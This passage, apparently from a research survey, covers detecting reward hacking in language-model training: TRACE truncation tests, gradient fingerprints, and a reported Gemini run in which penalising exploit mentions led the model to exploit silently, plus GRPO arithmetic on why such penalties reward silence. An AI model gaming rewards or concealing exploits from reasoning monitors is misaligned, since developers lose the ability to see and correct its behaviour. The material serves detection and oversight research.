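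Excluding detected exploits leaves the ones the audit missed in the training data, a problem similar to survivorship bias. If the audit catches 86% of exploits, the other 14% still earn reward, and they are likely to be the ones that look most like honest work. When a blocked command returns a message to the agent, as in Afifi and colleagues' forecasting environment, the message also shows the agent what the filter recognises.

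### Answering before the reasoning is finished

A monitor that reads a policy's reasoning fails if the policy uses a leak without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues, who devised the ID-number problems, proposed a test called TRACE that doesn't rely on the content of the reasoning. If a policy copies a leaked answer, it should be able to give that answer long before its written reasoning is complete.

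The test cuts off the reasoning at several points and forces the policy to answer immediately. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each point and averaged their training rewards. If $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward after a share $s$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar r(s)\,ds$$

Suppose a policy has to answer after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning. A policy that copies might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.96. One that works out the answer might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which averages 0.32. Wang and colleagues count a response as an exploit if its score on this measure is above the starting policy's average.

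The F1 score for detection combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of exploits caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. For a policy trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE came close to 1, while a monitor with 72 billion parameters levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller monitor scored less than 0.1. When answers to only about a quarter of the mathematics problems leaked, TRACE still rose above 0.8.

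TRACE also detected a grader fault that involved no leaked answer. The grader accepted any negative number, so policies wrote reasoning that looked normal and added a minus sign at the end. When forced to answer early, however, they already gave negative numbers.

The score can also help find a leak that nobody suspected. Wang and colleagues divided responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the ID numbers as the leak. When they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the model didn't find it.

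TRACE needs a task on which honest reasoning takes effort. On multiple-choice questions, a policy can guess early even without a leak. In one coding experiment, the smallest policy learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut short. The threshold is too high if the starting policy already exploits the leak. If training teaches the policy to write needlessly long reasoning, honest answers also appear early. The experiments didn't cover agents that use tools. An agent that opens a solution file halfway through its work would earn no reward before that point, so its curve might look much like an honest agent's.

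In principle, TRACE could also reveal a forecaster that remembers outcomes, because such a forecaster wouldn't need to reason about the evidence. Nobody seems to have tried this. Honest forecasts earn much of the available reward, so the curves would be closer together than in mathematics.

### Gradient fingerprints

For each response, *Gradient Fingerprints* calculates the gradient, which is the direction to move the model's weights to make that response more likely. The method is based on the idea that copying an answer and working it out involve different computations, and that the difference shows up in the gradient even if the text looks the same.

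A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so the method calculates it only for small added components in five layers and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint. It then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A reviewer, in these experiments a strong language model, reads the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the exploits. If a fingerprint's squared distance is $d_-$ from the centre of that cluster and $d_+$ from the other, its exploit score is

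$$S = \frac{e^{-d_-}}{e^{-d_+} + e^{-d_-}}$$

The study compared the method with TRACE and with a monitor that reads the reasoning:

| Task | Fingerprints | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a leaked solution | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Multiple-choice logic | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |

The logic result is less certain because no leak was involved. The researchers counted a right answer with faulty reasoning as an exploit and used GPT-5 to judge which reasoning was faulty.

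On mathematics, fingerprints detected copying from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE scored at most 0.53. They became less reliable around step 20, once exploits made up more than 90% of the responses, because the clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. The method is therefore most useful early, while the developer can still stop the run. It also depends on the reviewer recognising the exploits from the text. If the responses near both cluster centres look equally honest, the reviewer can't tell which cluster contains the exploits, even if the clusters are accurate.

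The researchers then used the method as a filter. They stopped training on the leaked mathematics problems after ten steps, when true accuracy was 30.5%, and sampled new responses. They kept those with correct answers, removed the suspected exploits, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy rose to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when TRACE chose the responses and 32.0% when they were chosen at random. On code, true accuracy started at 19.6% and rose to 23.3% with fingerprints, but fell below 16% with either alternative. Models trained without the leak scored much higher, at 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on code.

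### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A developer with a detector may be tempted to subtract points for every exploit it finds. Google did something like this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

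During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the penalty was working.

If the 26% applies to the same exploits, then for every 100 exploits at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, silent exploits rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned exploits about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, although this compares only two small runs. Google cites the case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in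 their reasoning.

Under GRPO, such a penalty can go wrong. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has three honest failures, which earn 0, and five exploits, which would each earn 1. Four of the exploits mention what they are doing, and a penalty cuts their reward to 0.5. The fifth doesn't mention it and keeps its full reward. Its advantage is then about 1.9, compared with 0.4 for each of the other four exploits and −1.1 for each honest failure. Raising the penalty until those four earn nothing is worse in one respect, because it raises the silent exploit's advantage to about 2.6. The update reinforces whatever distinguishes that rollout from the others, including its silence about the exploit.

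Other detectors probably have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would teach a policy to reveal the exploited answer only at the end of its reasoning, but they didn't test this. Adding mediocre strategies lowered the threshold in Gençay's searches. Wong and colleagues ran LeetCode training with penalties from realistic monitors, and most of these runs still ended in hacking.

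Filtering a fixed set of responses once, as the fingerprint study did, gives the policy no chance to adapt to the filter. Repeating the filter after every round of training would favour exploits that it misses, so it would gradually come to act like a penalty. To keep a detector trustworthy, a developer can use its alerts to find and repair the leak, and keep at least one detector out of training.

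Even without a penalty, written reasoning can become weaker evidence as models improve. Wang and colleagues found exploits harder to detect in stronger models because their reasoning was better. *Loss of Oversight*, written for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assesses how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate, based partly on 25 expert interviews.

How well a monitor works also depends on the form of the leak. Wang and colleagues' monitor usually caught a policy that had to decode a leaked answer in several steps, because the policy wrote the steps down, but it often missed one that could copy the answer directly. If models learn to do more steps without writing them down, the monitor will miss more exploits. A developer may also not know how well a model can control what its reasoning shows. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but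 the benchmark that measures it didn't exist when the model came out.

### Coverage of the four kinds of leak

Nearly all this work concerns grader-internal information. The methods could often be extended to look-ahead bias, for instance by planting a later commit in a repository and logging whether the agent reads it. Survivorship bias is harder to detect because it lies in which cases are missing, and most of the methods examine rollouts one at a time. The table includes relevant results from the earlier sections. An empty cell means none of the studies described here tested that combination.

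| Method | Look-ahead bias | Survivorship bias | Backtest overfitting | Grader-internal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out grader | | Screening traces with the intended reward prevented exploitation in one Countdown-Code model | Stricter tests measured the inflation from weak MBPP tests | Exposes programs fitted to visible tests, but not copied solutions |
| Planted leaks | | | | Log every access to planted solutions and tests |
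| Impossible tasks | | | | Reveal special-casing and tampering with visible tests |
| Scripted cheats | | | | Found holes in graders before release |
| Reading solutions and transcripts | TEMPO's checker finds claims with late dates | | | Catches most exploits on short problems and about half in large projects |
| TRACE | | | | Detects copied answers and some grader faults |
| Gradient fingerprints | | | | Detect copied answers early in training |
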